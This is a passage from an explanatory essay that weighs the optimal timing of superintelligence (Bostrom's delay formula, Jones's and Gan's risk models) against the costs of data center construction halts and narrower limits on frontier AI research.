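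Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the risk Jones finds acceptable. That risk falls toward zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but exceeds 90% in one of his cases if it does, partly because longer lives permanently enlarge the population and he counts the additional people as a benefit. However, Jones compares using AI with never using it, so the higher figure is an argument against a permanent ban. A year's delay would only postpone the longer lives.

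The model's biggest weakness is that nobody knows the risk. Jones describes his yearly figures as "completely made up." He also leaves out safety research, and acknowledges that waiting until AI is safer may be best. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses, and after a 2025 correction to its code, a pause was the best choice in some cases. Another objection is that Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider extinction worse and would accept less risk than his tables suggest.

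### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

In his paper, Bostrom considers only the effects on people alive now. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Building it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

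Waiting can still be better than building it immediately, because safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk and r is how fast safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ afterward. If the result is negative, people should build superintelligence right away. The table gives some of the delays listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

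| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at the start: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when the risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research makes very little progress, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough.

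Bostrom's shorter delays depend on a questionable death rate. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, so that people have an average of 40 years left to live. The actual figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged. At that rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, which would shorten the best delay somewhat.

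Different people would also choose different delays. Old and sick people have more to lose from waiting than young and healthy people, who have more time to wait for a safer system. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favors moving faster. Jones finds that poor people would accept more risk than rich people because they would gain more from extra consumption.

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready to use. He therefore favors developing AI quickly, then pausing for a few months or years shortly before deploying it widely. This is an argument against halting data center construction now. He also warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another one when they need it.

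Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the AI Futures Project's estimates to model the period from the full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. In his model, a 12-month pause at the start of this period, with research compute moved to safety, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if safety research becomes much more productive later and early findings go out of date. Even then, choosing the best date lowers the risk by just three more percentage points.

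Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, considers Bostrom's support for fast development abhorrent in the present circumstances. Readers who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that its narrow moral view largely determines its answer. People alive now also care about their descendants and humanity's future, so a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves out much of what they want. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics, and that governments care much more about current citizens than about people in the distant future.

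Other commenters argue that AI could leave people worse off than dead, for instance if a few powerful people used it to rule everyone else permanently. Some would rather extend lives through medical research that doesn't require superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but notes that this progress has been slow so far.

### Cost per month of delay

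Halting data center construction is an expensive way to slow frontier AI because most of the computing it restricts serves other purposes. Purser points out in Asterisk that the federal bill's definition covers many ordinary cloud data centers, which run services such as online banking, shopping and video streaming. Research by frontier developers probably uses no more than about a quarter of even the world's AI compute.

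Suppose AI compute would grow fourfold in a year to 400 units, with 100 going to frontier research and 300 to everyone else, including the developers' own customers. The table compares a construction halt with a limit on only frontier research, assuming progress depends only on compute.

| Rule | Frontier research | Everyone else | Delay | Others' loss per month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 300 | – | – |
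| Construction halt, everyone loses half | 50 | 150 | 6 months | 25 units |
| Construction halt, developers outbid other users | 75 | 125 | 2.5 months | 70 units |
| Limit on frontier research | 50 | 350 | 6 months | None (they gain 50 units) |

A limit on frontier research makes computing cheaper for everyone else, because developers can use the freed chips to serve customers. In Gan's model, customers normally get 45% of a developer's compute. If a pause on research gave them all of it, the service they received from existing AI models would be worth about 1.5 times as much, but they would wait longer for better ones.

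Requiring more safety research would reduce the value customers get from AI services. The cheapest plan Gan finds that meets both his safety limit and a 12-month limit on delay starts with 7.5 months of only safety research. Customers would lose about half the value of two years' service, or 4.1% of the value of five years' service, which is roughly half a percent for each month of delay. An 8% risk of catastrophe would remain.

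These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. Gan finds that if it didn't reduce risk at all, the project's proposed minimum shares for customers and safety research would slightly increase the danger, because the world would spend longer with each risky model.

Other narrow rules would allow development to continue. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for their own research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. It also proposes that outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk for each company. IFP would set thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research and push companies to move resources elsewhere only after they crossed one. IFP's approach would cost little if the danger never appeared.

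Narrow rules are harder to enforce than a construction halt, partly because companies will try to persuade inspectors that their AI is safe.

### Whether only blunt tools can pass

Some safety advocates would accept a costly measure because it has a better chance of becoming law. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* argues for tolerating parts of a data center moratorium to strengthen the coalition against AI, though it doesn't defend a moratorium as good policy. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, though its costs might sometimes outweigh its benefits.

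Opposition to data centers is popular. Depp cites a July 2026 poll in which 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community. In August, the Republican governor of Texas ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until the state finished an audit.

No American halt so far covers more than one state, and a single state's halt hardly slows AI. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a state banning data centers for a year would delay AI by 5 to 10 hours, even if companies didn't build the blocked sites elsewhere. At that rate, a one-month delay would take at least 73 such bans, more than there are states. The estimate also implies that a national construction halt would delay AI by less than the 1.5 to 6 months estimated from growth in compute.

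Masley also fears that a moratorium could make narrower rules less likely. Politicians could take credit for acting on AI by stopping data centers, and voters might then see little need for rules on dangerous models. He notes that when pollsters ask people to explain in their own words why they oppose data centers, very few mention the dangers that concern safety advocates.

A measure's popularity helps only if the measure does more good than harm. If we count only people alive now, a national halt that delayed AI by 2.5 months would have to lower a 20% risk by about 0.13 percentage points to make up for the deaths during the delay. The reduction would have to be larger to also justify the burden on everyone else who uses computing.
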